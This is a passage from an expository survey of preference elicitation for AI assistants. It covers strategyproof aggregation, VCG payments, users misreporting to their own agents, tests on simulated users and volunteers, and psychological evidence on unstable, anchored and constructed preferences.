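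Suppose one person values only brevity in a chatbot's answers and another values only warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and style B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both people answer truthfully, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first person pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first person's real score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second person's falls from 0.5 to 0.

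A method is *strategyproof* if answering truthfully is always each person's best strategy, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k people, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. With one person, the bound no longer limits the method, because it should follow that person anyway.

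Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by also assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method estimates each person's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. If three housemates want the thermostat at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the median is 20, and the third housemate can't raise it by asking for 30. Estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per person. As both the number of people and the number of comparisons grow, the method converges to the best average result.

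Payments offer another solution. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) considers a grid operator that asks households to shift their use of electricity. The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism bases each person's payment on how their participation affects everyone else. In a simple example, two households could postpone their laundry, at a cost of £2 to one and £5 to the other. The operator picks the first and pays it £5, the other household's cost. The first household gains nothing by exaggerating its own cost, and if it claims £6, it loses the deal and a £3 profit.

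Households usually can't state their costs in pounds, so the operator estimates them from pairwise comparisons. Landolt and colleagues prove that the most a household can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of comparisons it answers. Halving the possible gain takes about four times as many comparisons. If the operator repeats the process over T rounds and keeps learning, the total loss grows only as T^(2/3). The proof assumes that costs are linear in known features and that people's random errors follow a logit choice model with a known β.

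### An assistant that cannot pay

An assistant that works for one person usually has no money to hand out, which rules out some of these remedies.

| Remedy | For an assistant that can't pay |
|---|---|
| Carry out one randomly drawn answer | Works for small, frequent choices such as meals, but nobody wants to sign a lease at random |
| Invert the overstatement | Fails without payment probabilities that the user knows and responds to |
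| Compare every candidate outcome | Works, since the reward is the chosen option itself, but only for very small problems |
| Scoring rule for beliefs | Needs money, or points that the user values like money |
| Button for signalling disinterest | Works |
| Median of several people's weights | Works for a household or team if the system can adjust each feature separately |
| VCG payments | Fails |

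But an assistant that tries to do what is best for its user may not need a remedy. If truthful answers would lead it to an option within r of the best one available, lying can gain the user at most r, because even the best option is at most that much better. The assistant's decision gives the user the incentive to be truthful that a payment would otherwise provide, so any method that achieves low regret with truthful answers is close to incentive compatible.

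This argument requires that the answers don't change the menu. If an assistant stops searching as soon as the tenant calls a flat acceptable, the tenant has a reason to reject acceptable flats, just as with the rising price list. The assistant can remove that reason by deciding in advance how long to search and choosing from everything it finds.

Truthful answers must also lead to good decisions, and they may not if the assistant's model is wrong. For example, the second ten minutes saved may be worth only £6 each to the tenant, while the assistant applies £10.70 to every minute. If the only decision left is whether to pay £9 a minute for the second ten, a tenant who understands the assistant should claim a rate of £8, so that the assistant correctly declines. People who deliberately teach a machine, like the person who makes one paperclip and one staple despite slightly preferring staples,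 also depart from their literal preferences to get a better result.

The argument fails altogether when other people respond to what the assistant does. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users whose software agents compete with one another. Each agent tries to maximise its user's profit, given what the user has told it.

For example, two firms might each make a product for £50 a unit. The price is £100 minus £1 for every unit the two firms produce in total. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs to make, and the agents learn how much to produce.

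| Cost reported by firm 1 | Cost reported by firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 (true) | £50 (true) | £278 | £278 |
| £37.50 | £50 (true) | £312.50 | £156.25 |
| £40 | £40 | £200 | £200 |

When firm 1 understates its costs, its agent produces more than its true costs justify. The other firm's agent responds by cutting production, and firm 1 gains more from that cut than it loses by overproducing. Firm 2 has the same incentive. When both firms report £40, neither can gain by changing its report alone, although both earn less than they would if both told the truth.

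The lie commits the agent to behaving more aggressively than the firm's real interests would justify. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that such incentives are common. In one large class of games, users have a reason to mislead their own agents whenever they could gain by committing to a strategy before the others move. Similarly, a tenant might understate to their assistant how much they care about commuting, so that it negotiates a lower rent with the landlord's software.

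A preference learned this way can be useful in the contest it was meant for but harmful elsewhere. If firm 1 reports a cost of £37.50 a unit when its true cost is £50, its agent will accept a later offer of £45 a unit for a separate order, and the firm will lose £5 on every unit.

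## Tests on simulated users and volunteers

Every proof so far starts from an assumption about how people answer. To find out how the methods perform in practice, researchers test them on volunteers and on simulated users, which are programs that answer the learner's questions.

### What each design can measure

To build a simulated tenant, a programmer sets the value of a minute at £10.70 and picks a rule for turning that value into answers, for example logit choice with β = 0.5. If the learner returns £10.20, the programmer knows the estimate is off by 50p, and can repeat the test with a thousand other tenants. But if the learner assumes the same logit rule that the programmer picked, its model of the user can't be wrong. A good result then mostly confirms that the mathematics and the code are right.

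A real tenant gives realistic answers, but researchers cannot look up the true figure. They therefore test how well the learner predicts answers that were held back from it, though this score can understate or overstate recovery. If the tenant makes mistakes on 20 per cent of questions, a learner that has found the true value of £10.70 exactly will still predict only about 80 per cent of the answers. If the tenant trusts an out-of-date timetable throughout and answers as if a minute were worth £8, a learner that returns £8 will predict every answer despite having the wrong value.

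A compromise is to tell volunteers what to want, for instance by asking them to choose flats for a friend who values a minute at £10.70. Real people then make the choices, and researchers know which preferences the method should recover. However, this removes a large part of what makes real elicitation hard, which is that people can be mistaken or undecided about their own wishes.

### Simulations for the heart transplant study

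Zilberstein and colleagues tested methods on simulated users to decide which one to use with people. Each simulated user had random weights on six goals, and each method could make at most 250 queries.

When the answers contained no errors, random questions never reached the target accuracy within that limit. Iterative sieving needed more than 100 queries for the stricter targets, and cutting planes needed up to about 50. The hybrid of the two needed fewer queries than either, and about as many as attribute-wise binary search.

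The next simulations added errors under the margin model. Before each comparison, the program shifted the utility of one option by a random amount of up to δ, and the largest δ was 0.1. The binary search lost the most accuracy, and the hybrid's error was 30 per cent lower than the binary search's.

Even so, the hybrid's estimates were much less accurate than the target, which was a distance of 0.05 between the estimated and true weights. At high noise, Zilberstein and colleagues report only that the distance stayed below 0.35. The effect on decisions is milder because regret grows with the square of this distance. If every profile of length one is available, an error of 0.35 reduces utility by about 6 per cent from the best attainable.

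No simulated user misread a screen, changed their mind or had non-linear preferences over the goals, so the simulations don't show how well the hybrid works for people who do.

### Twenty-six volunteers

The 26 people who completed the real interview came from academic communities, and 14 of them had doctorates. In one comparison, option B meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged areas. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

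The interviews took 39.8 queries on average, with a range from 17 to 74. The average is close to the simulated figure, but this is weak evidence that the participants fitted the model. The number of queries depends on how fast the answers shrink the set of possible weights, and wrong answers shrink it too, as in bisection.

Each participant then answered ten random questions that the learner hadn't used. At a tolerance of 0.1, a prediction counts as correct if the learned utility of the option the participant chose is at most 0.1 below that of the other option.

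| Tolerance | Correct, all answers | Correct, without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

With no tolerance, a "too close to call" answer almost certainly counts as a miss, because two computed utilities are rarely exactly equal. Only 12 of the 260 answers were "too close to call", and 80.0 per cent is the fairer figure.

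The 93.6 per cent score is much less impressive than it looks, because any answer counts as correct when the two options differ in utility by less than 0.1. That is a large gap in this study, where utilities run from 0 to 1. If the test questions were spread evenly over all profiles of length one, and the weights were as uneven as the participants', roughly half the pairs would differ by less than 0.1. Someone who answered at random would then score about 75 per cent.

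Zilberstein and colleagues also excluded 22 people who started the interview but left early, after 8.3 queries on average. These dropouts were 46 per cent of everyone who started. Some may have been busy, but people who find the comparisons confusing or have no settled view are more likely to leave and probably harder to predict. If the learner could have predicted 60 per cent of the dropouts' answers, for example, the overall score would have been about 69 per cent instead of 75.8.

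### Why the misses exceed the proven error

The hybrid's estimate is proven to be within 0.05 of the true weights for a person who has linear utility, answers without errors and whose preferences don't change. For such a person, an estimate off by 0.05 would mispredict only about two or three per cent of random questions, but the hybrid's estimate mispredicted about a quarter of the answers.

Under the assumptions, it would also never miss by more than about 0.07. Two profiles of length one with no negative scores are at most √2 apart, so an error of 0.05 in the weights can change the gap between their utilities by at most 0.05 × √2. But 6.4 per cent of the answers that expressed a preference missed by more than 0.1, so at least one of the assumptions must be false for some participants.

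It is much harder to say which one. Consider three hypothetical participants.

- Ana insists on a waiting-list survival rate of at least 60 per cent and trades off the other goals only once that is met. Her utility isn't linear, so no set of weights fits her.
- Ben has linear utility but slips on one question in five. Even the exact weights would predict only 80 per cent of his answers.
- Chloe starts out caring mostly about deaths. After thirty screens she gives more weight to disadvantaged patients, and the learner's estimate mixes her old and new weights.

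All three could end up with a score of 80 per cent. The size of the misses doesn't distinguish between them either. About two thirds of the misses disappear at a tolerance of 0.1, so most are fairly close calls. Random slips are most likely on close calls, but a slightly wrong utility form or a slight shift in weights would also mainly change the answers there.

Individual scores are not very informative because each is based on only ten questions. If every participant had the same 75.8 per cent chance of matching each prediction, their scores would still vary with a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 16.3 points, so chance accounts for most of the differences between participants.

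The ten test questions were new. Repeating some earlier questions would have helped to identify Ben, since people don't always answer the same question the same way.

### Can a language model find what the weights miss?

Zilberstein and colleagues also looked for evidence of non-linear preferences in participants' written explanations of their choices. The explanations were optional, and 13 participants wrote them. If linear weights miss something that people can put into words, a language model that reads the explanations should predict better.

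None of the three language models predicted these participants' test answers as well as the linear weights, which were right 82.3 per cent of the time. The language models scored between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent from the answers and explanations alone, and between 72.3 and 79.2 per cent when they also saw the linear model's weights and prediction. A third version used the linear prediction for clear cases and the language model for close ones, and scored at most 77.7 per cent.

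This supports linear weights as a practical choice, but it doesn't show that the participants' preferences were linear. The language models could see the linear prediction and still did worse than it, so they must have been wrong more often than right when they overruled it. A better reader of the same explanations might not do worse. Two of the three models were small: GPT-5.4-mini and a seven-billion-parameter version of Mistral. The test also had only 130 questions, so the gap between 82.3 and 79.2 per cent comes to four answers.

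The 13 people who wrote explanations were easier to predict than the rest, whose score works out at about 69 per cent. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that those 13 were more engaged. If so, some of the wrong predictions reflect how carefully people answered rather than what they wanted.

### Asking where two estimates disagree

Random test questions are inefficient because most can't distinguish a good estimate from a slightly worse one. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018) avoided this problem in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*. Their subjects first divided a budget between two assets, repeatedly and at different prices. Each asset paid out in a different, equally likely event, so the subjects' choices revealed their attitudes to risk.

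The researchers then estimated each subject's preferences in two ways. The standard method selects the utility function whose best portfolios are closest to the ones the subject chose. The researchers' own method selects the utility function under which the subject appears to have wasted the least money. The waste is how much less the subject could have spent, according to that function, on something just as good as the portfolio they picked.

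Finally, each subject chose from pairs of portfolios that the two estimates ranked in opposite orders, so each choice matched only one method's prediction. The method based on wasted money predicted these choices significantly better.

Both methods used the same choices and the same family of utility functions, so the way a learner handles inconsistent answers can matter even when the data are identical. However, the design can only rank the two estimates, and the better one may still be far from the person's true preferences. Its success rate here is also a poor guide to its success on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions on which the two estimates disagreed. Choosing questions this way would have made the comparison between linear weights and language models more informative, since only questions on which those two disagreed could affect the result.

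### Language models that ask the questions

The interviews described so far all used fixed attributes and a choice between two options. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate the interview questions in ordinary English. They call this *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE.

"Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models" reports an experiment in which 388 people each had five minutes to convey their views on one of three subjects: which news articles they like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. Some participants wrote a description, and some of those in the news group labelled existing articles. The others answered questions from GPT-4, which were yes-or-no questions, open-ended questions or requests to react to invented examples.

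Everyone then judged a fixed set of test cases (16 articles, 28 bread thefts or 54 email addresses), and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had said. When GPT-4 gave an 80 per cent chance that someone would like an article, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. Li and colleagues measured how far this score rose above its level before the conversation, and counted earlier gains more heavily.

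Open-ended questions did significantly better than the alternatives for news articles and email addresses, and about as well as a written description for moral judgements. People generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

For email addresses, participants reported what they believed the rules to be, so that result concerns knowledge rather than preference. Questioning had a clear advantage in only one of the two subjects that involve people's values or tastes. Each combination of subject and method had only 20 to 30 participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage in moral judgements.

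Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 changed people's views. For each test case, they found a similar share of yes answers among people who had written a description and people who had answered GPT-4's questions. The questions therefore probably didn't push people's views in one general direction. This doesn't rule out individual changes, because the shares would stay the same if the questions made five people stricter about stealing bread and five others more lenient.

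### Picking the best of twenty answers

A learner that only has to choose one item from a short list needs much less information. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) introduces UserAlign, a method for this case. A generative model produces 20 written answers or 40 images for a request, such as what to cook for dinner. The user compares a few pairs, and UserAlign uses those comparisons to pick one answer or image.

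The theoretical version of UserAlign assumes logit choice and guarantees a nearly best answer with high probability, but it rules out sets of weights so slowly that it needs too many comparisons. The practical version treats every comparison as error-free and discards any set of weights that disagrees with one. If contradictory comparisons eliminate every set, it uses the weights that fit the comparisons best.

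Pădurean and colleagues first tested this on simulated users. Some answered by logit choice, some made no errors, and others were GPT-4o-mini playing characters. With all three, UserAlign reached a good answer in fewer comparisons than the cautious version. Its assumption was false for the logit users, but with so few questions, the speed it gained outweighed the damage from mistakes.

They then recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half played an assigned character and half followed their own taste. At the end, each person compared the selected item with the one the generative model would have produced by default. The table gives the share who preferred the selected item.

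| Task | Preferences | Item picked at random | After random comparisons | After UserAlign's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 10 comparisons | Assigned character | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Food, 10 comparisons | Own | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, 20 comparisons | Assigned character | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images, 20 comparisons | Own | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Asking people any questions at all made the largest difference, since even random comparisons raised the share from below half to more than three quarters. Choosing the questions well added less, and less still when people followed their own taste. In that case the gain for images was 3.2 points, which is within chance variation because each of the two figures has a standard error of more than three points. The tests with simulated users and role-players therefore overstated the value of UserAlign's choice of questions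 for people with their own preferences.

These figures measure decisions, so they don't show that UserAlign learned anyone's preferences in general. They may also be somewhat high, because UserAlign includes its current top candidate in every comparison. Many participants had probably already seen the final item and picked it, and some may have picked it again to be consistent.

### How much the answers add

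A learner can also ask fewer questions by using what it knows about other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Pep, which first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, someone who worries about a medicine's safety may also want reassurance. Pep then asks a new user five questions, choosing them based on the earlier answers, and predicts the rest of the profile. GPT-4.1 uses the prediction to write a personalised response.

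All the users were simulated, with 50 for each of 100 problems in each of four fields. Each problem had 20 to 30 possible preferences, and a user typically cared about two to four of them. A language model judged the responses. A score of 0 means a response is no better than a generic one, and 100 means it is as good as one written with the user's full profile.

| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
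|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume average preferences | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Pep | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise that Pep averages 80.8 and the trained language model 68.5. A system that asks nothing and assumes every user is average scores 75.5, so the five answers add about five points to Pep's score, and most of that score does not depend on the individual user. The trained language model scored lower than the system that asks nothing in three of the four fields. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions, whatever they answered.

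Most of the gain from asking questions comes from knowing which preferences tend to occur together. Five well-chosen questions closed 24 per cent of the gap between average preferences and the full profile, while five random questions closed 21 per cent. Without these learned links, even six questions made little difference.

It is unknown whether the gain would carry over to people. The simulated users always reported their preferences correctly when Pep asked, but Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give noisy or inconsistent answers and may change their minds. Real preferences may also be less closely linked than the simulated ones, in which case Pep would have to ask about more of them directly.

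### Helping people build a house

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested assistance games in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

The assistant watches which blocks the person places and removes, and uses this to predict the finished house and the person's next actions. It searches ahead for the most useful thing to do. It trains on simulated builders because learning from people would take far too long. The simulated builders therefore have to behave like people.

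Few studies of simulated users check whether those users act like real people, but Laidlaw and colleagues did. They recorded five people building houses and measured how well different simulated builders predicted the people's actions. They used *cross entropy*, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people did.

| Builder | Cross entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
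|---|---|---|
| Approximately logit choice | 12.23 | 99% |
| Plans ahead to maximise reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates recorded people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitator typically assigned a probability of about 15 per cent to the action a person took, while the logit builder assigned it about 1 in 200,000. Logit choice may work much better for choosing between two flats than for choosing among thousands of possible building moves, but a designer can't assume it is accurate.

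The pure imitator predicts single actions best, but it builds only half as much as people do in the same time because its small mistakes accumulate. A simulated user can therefore pass a test on individual answers and still behave unlike a person over a whole session. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the builder that combines imitation and planning, which comes close to people on both measures.

With their assistant, this builder had to place or remove 179 blocks instead of 245, and the assistant built 26 per cent of the house. An assistant that had learned by copying a human expert saved the builder only four actions and built 3 per cent.

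Volunteers then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two assistants and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the copying assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. When the new assistant built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

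Because the researchers assigned the house, they knew the goal exactly and could measure success without predicting anyone's answers. But the builders also knew exactly what they wanted. Someone designing their own house might remove a block because they have changed their mind about the wall, and an assistant that treats the removal as a correction of its own mistake would take down the rest of the wall.

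## Studies that ask the same person again

The convergence proofs assume that a person's preference stays the same while the learner works. Researchers can test this by asking the same person the same question again, or by asking it in a different form.

### Repeated kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions included the years of life each patient would gain and how many elderly dependents they had. Participants made 60 of these choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks.

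Every session repeated the same six choices, with the patients and their details in a new order so that people were less likely to recognise them. In the larger of two studies, each choice appeared twice per session, so a participant could see it up to 20 times. The researchers recruited 82 people for this study and analysed data from the 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

| Choice | Share of all answers that favoured the more popular patient | Average share of a person's answers that favoured their own usual patient |
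|---|---|---|
| Three clear cases | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Controversial case 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial case 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial case 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six. In the smaller study, which had 19 people and simpler descriptions, the corresponding shares for the three harder cases were 90 to 95 per cent.

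Boerstler and colleagues call the share in the last column *stability*. It is a generous measure, because someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 per cent on average. It is also higher than the chance that a person gives the same answer on two occasions. That chance was roughly 80 per cent for the controversial cases, judging by the averages and the spread between participants.

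Slips of the finger probably explain little of this, because participants confirmed each choice in a separate window and went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one (13.7 seconds on average against 9.1 in controversial case 2).

The best explanation in the data for why people changed their answers is that some choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted logit weights to each person's answers and used them to score the patients. In the controversial cases, people changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores. A logit choice model predicts this pattern, unlike a model with a fixed error rate, so a search that moves toward near-ties is likely to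 be slow.

The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 80% |
| Two different people | 73% |
| Two samples of choices made by a fixed artificial rule | 89% |

Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80 and 89 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But the artificial rule made no random errors, and such errors in a person's training answers would lower the agreement between models even if the person's weights stayed the same. A fairer comparison would add random errors to the rule's answers too.

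The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, which made them less noisy than the single-session models. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also collected preferences over two weeks, found that models of individuals predicted better than models of groups.

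### How self-agreement limits prediction

Suppose the tenant has a firm preference but answers each question wrongly with probability e, independently each time. Two answers to the same question match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

(1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

With an error rate of 10 per cent, the tenant repeats an answer 82 per cent of the time, while a learner that knew the exact preference would predict 90 per cent of the answers. The ceiling on held-out prediction is therefore higher than self-agreement. If s is the rate of self-agreement, the ceiling is

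(1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2.

A held-out score of 80 per cent is close to perfect for someone who repeats 70 per cent of their answers, since their ceiling is 82 per cent. The same score is poor for someone who repeats 98 per cent, because their ceiling is 99 per cent. The formula assumes one error rate for all questions, so it overstates the ceiling if some questions are much harder than others.

A tenant who gives the same answer 82 per cent of the time across two sessions might have stable preferences and make errors, or might make no errors but have an 18 per cent chance of changing their mind between sessions. The learner should pool all the answers if the disagreements are errors and use the latest answer if the tenant's preferences have changed, but it can't distinguish these cases from two sessions alone.

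A third session can help distinguish independent error from a change of mind. If the cause is independent error, the first and third answers also match 82 per cent of the time. If the tenant changes their mind with the same probability before each new session, the first and third answers match only if they have changed their mind twice or not at all, which happens 0.82² + 0.18² = 70 per cent of the time. A third session can't distinguish error from moods that come and go within a day, because the match rate is the same in both cases, however long the gap between sessions.

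Agreement between two raters doesn't show whether either would give the same rating again. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate emotional support written by AI and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 for how well a response soothed the user but only 0.40 for a rating called "endorse". The lower figure could mean that the two experts have different standards, or that each would give a different rating on another day.

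### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Repeating a question in the same form can only reveal inconsistency within that form. Psychologists found a larger problem when they changed the form.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. A *preference reversal* occurs when someone chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other.

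| Bets | People | Price requested | Reversals after choosing the safe bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary | 173 | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary | 66 | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| Played for money | 14 | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet. They rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't indifferent.

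Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random errors could explain the reversals. They assumed that each person truly prefers one bet but sometimes reports the opposite when choosing or pricing. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet. Whatever the error rates, p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, but fitting the three experiments would require values of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. Even at 0.25, the closest possible value, the model predicts equal numbers of reversals in each direction. In the first experiment, people chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5 per cent of all responses, and did the opposite in 3.1 per cent.

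Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards by too little. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. The small adjustment barely affects the price of the safe bet, since $4 is already close to what it is worth, but pricing the long shot starts at $16 and needs a large adjustment. In the first experiment, the selling prices of long shots were $3.56 above their average value, while those of safe bets were 7 cents below it.

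One participant in the experiment with real bets shows how little giving consistent answers can prove about a person's true preferences. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of his interview, he chose the safe bet all three times they asked. But he priced the long shot higher every time, at 500, 650 and 550 points, compared with 400 for the safe bet. A retest of either his choices or which bet he priced higher would find no inconsistency, even though the two contradict each other.

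Such a person is open to a *money pump*. At his final prices, he would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would lose 150 points and hold neither bet, and the other player could repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 participants about their reversals and explained the pump to those who stood by their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the pump. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

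In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists Grether and Plott describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid 44 students a flat fee and had 46 others play for money. The flat-fee group reversed 56 per cent of their choices of the safe bet, and the group playing for money reversed 70 per cent. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

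Random error may still contribute to reversals, and Collins and James (2015) argue that it explains them in combination with the form of the question. For an assistant that learns preferences, the form is the more serious concern. If one assistant learns from a person's choices and another from the prices they state, the two can recommend opposite bets. Each could still do well on held-out questions of its own kind, so those tests would not reveal the problem.

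### Prices that depend on an irrelevant number

The price a person says they would pay can also depend on what they heard just before. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real purchases.

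Students with above-median numbers offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the rest, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The irrelevant number changed how much students would pay but hardly affected how they ranked the products.

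The students may not have known what owning a keyboard would be like. To rule out this explanation, Ariely and colleagues played people an unpleasant noise, then asked how much money they would need to hear it again.

| Experiment | People | Irrelevant number | Average payment demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short noises, nine rounds | 132 | 10 cents or 50 cents | 40 cents or 60 cents |
| Noises ten times as long | 90 | Social security number below or above the median | $3.55 or $5.76 |
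| Auctions, one-minute noise | 53 | 10 cents or $1 | 67 cents or $2.11 |

People in every group demanded more for longer noises, but the gap between the groups' prices didn't narrow over nine rounds of listening and pricing. In another experiment, 44 people each heard three different noises, with suggested payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen all three amounts. Those who had started at 90 cents still demanded 63 cents, against 45 cents for those who had started at 10, even though the latest suggestion was 10 cents for the first group and 90 for the second.

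An assistant's first query has the same form as the opening question in these experiments. If the assistant starts by asking the tenant whether a minute is worth £8, the tenant's later answers may move towards £8, and the same could happen with £3. Either way, the answers could be perfectly consistent, and the search would settle on a precise figure. To find out whether the first amount had influenced the answers, the assistant would have to repeat the interview starting from a different amount, preferably after the tenant had forgotten the first interview.

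The size of the effect is disputed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*). Another team reported that it had failed to replicate the results with noises, but Uri, Joe and Leif reply that this team's data were entirely consistent with the original data (*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, 2013). The threefold differences between the business students are therefore a poor guide to how large an effect an assistant should expect.

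### Defending a choice one did not make

If a person's answers are in doubt, the learner might read them back and ask for reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested how well people notice a wrong record of their choice. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

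Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or at most 26 per cent including those they said afterwards they had suspected. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. They later swapped samples of jam and tea in the same way. People detected no more than a third of those swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

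This weakens two safeguards. If participants were equally inattentive to the confirmation window in the kidney study, it would have caught few slips, so their seldom going back is only modest evidence that they had picked the patient they meant to. Explanations are also less informative than they seem. If an assistant wrongly recorded that someone preferred the quieter flat and asked why, that person might sincerely explain why they like quiet.

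The experiments provide weaker evidence about preferences that matter to people. Choosing between strangers' faces or between jams has no real consequences. A tenant would presumably notice if the lease were for a different flat from the one they chose.

### Constructed or discovered preferences

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the economist Charles Plott interpret inconsistent answers differently. Slovic holds that people often have no preference ready when asked and construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. Plott holds that people have underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them.

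*The preference reversal phenomenon*, by Cox and Grether, provides some of the best evidence for discovery. They had people price bets in repeated auctions with feedback. Reversals appeared in the first round as usual, but after five rounds most people's prices agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals were no longer mostly in one direction. On this view, the early experiments tested people before they had learned the task.

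People can become consistent without discovering a true preference. In the auctions for unpleasant noises, bids within most groups moved closer together over time, as they would if people were learning what the noise was worth to them, but each group settled near its own arbitrary level. Ariely and colleagues suggest that bidders learn from one another's prices, and note that Cox and Grether's subjects also adjusted their bids to the market price.

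A good test would therefore start people from different numbers or wordings and see whether practice brings them to the same answer. It should if people are discovering preferences they already have. If they are constructing preferences, their answers may become more consistent but still differ depending on where they started. The noise experiments favour construction by this test, but they concern the price of something people don't normally buy.

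Neither view has to hold everywhere. The 99 per cent stability in clear kidney cases would be hard to explain if people made up their preferences on the spot. The students also ranked the keyboard above the trackball despite a threefold difference in price. Construction looks most plausible for close calls and for amounts of money. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* makes the bolder claim that people may not reliably know whether even a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

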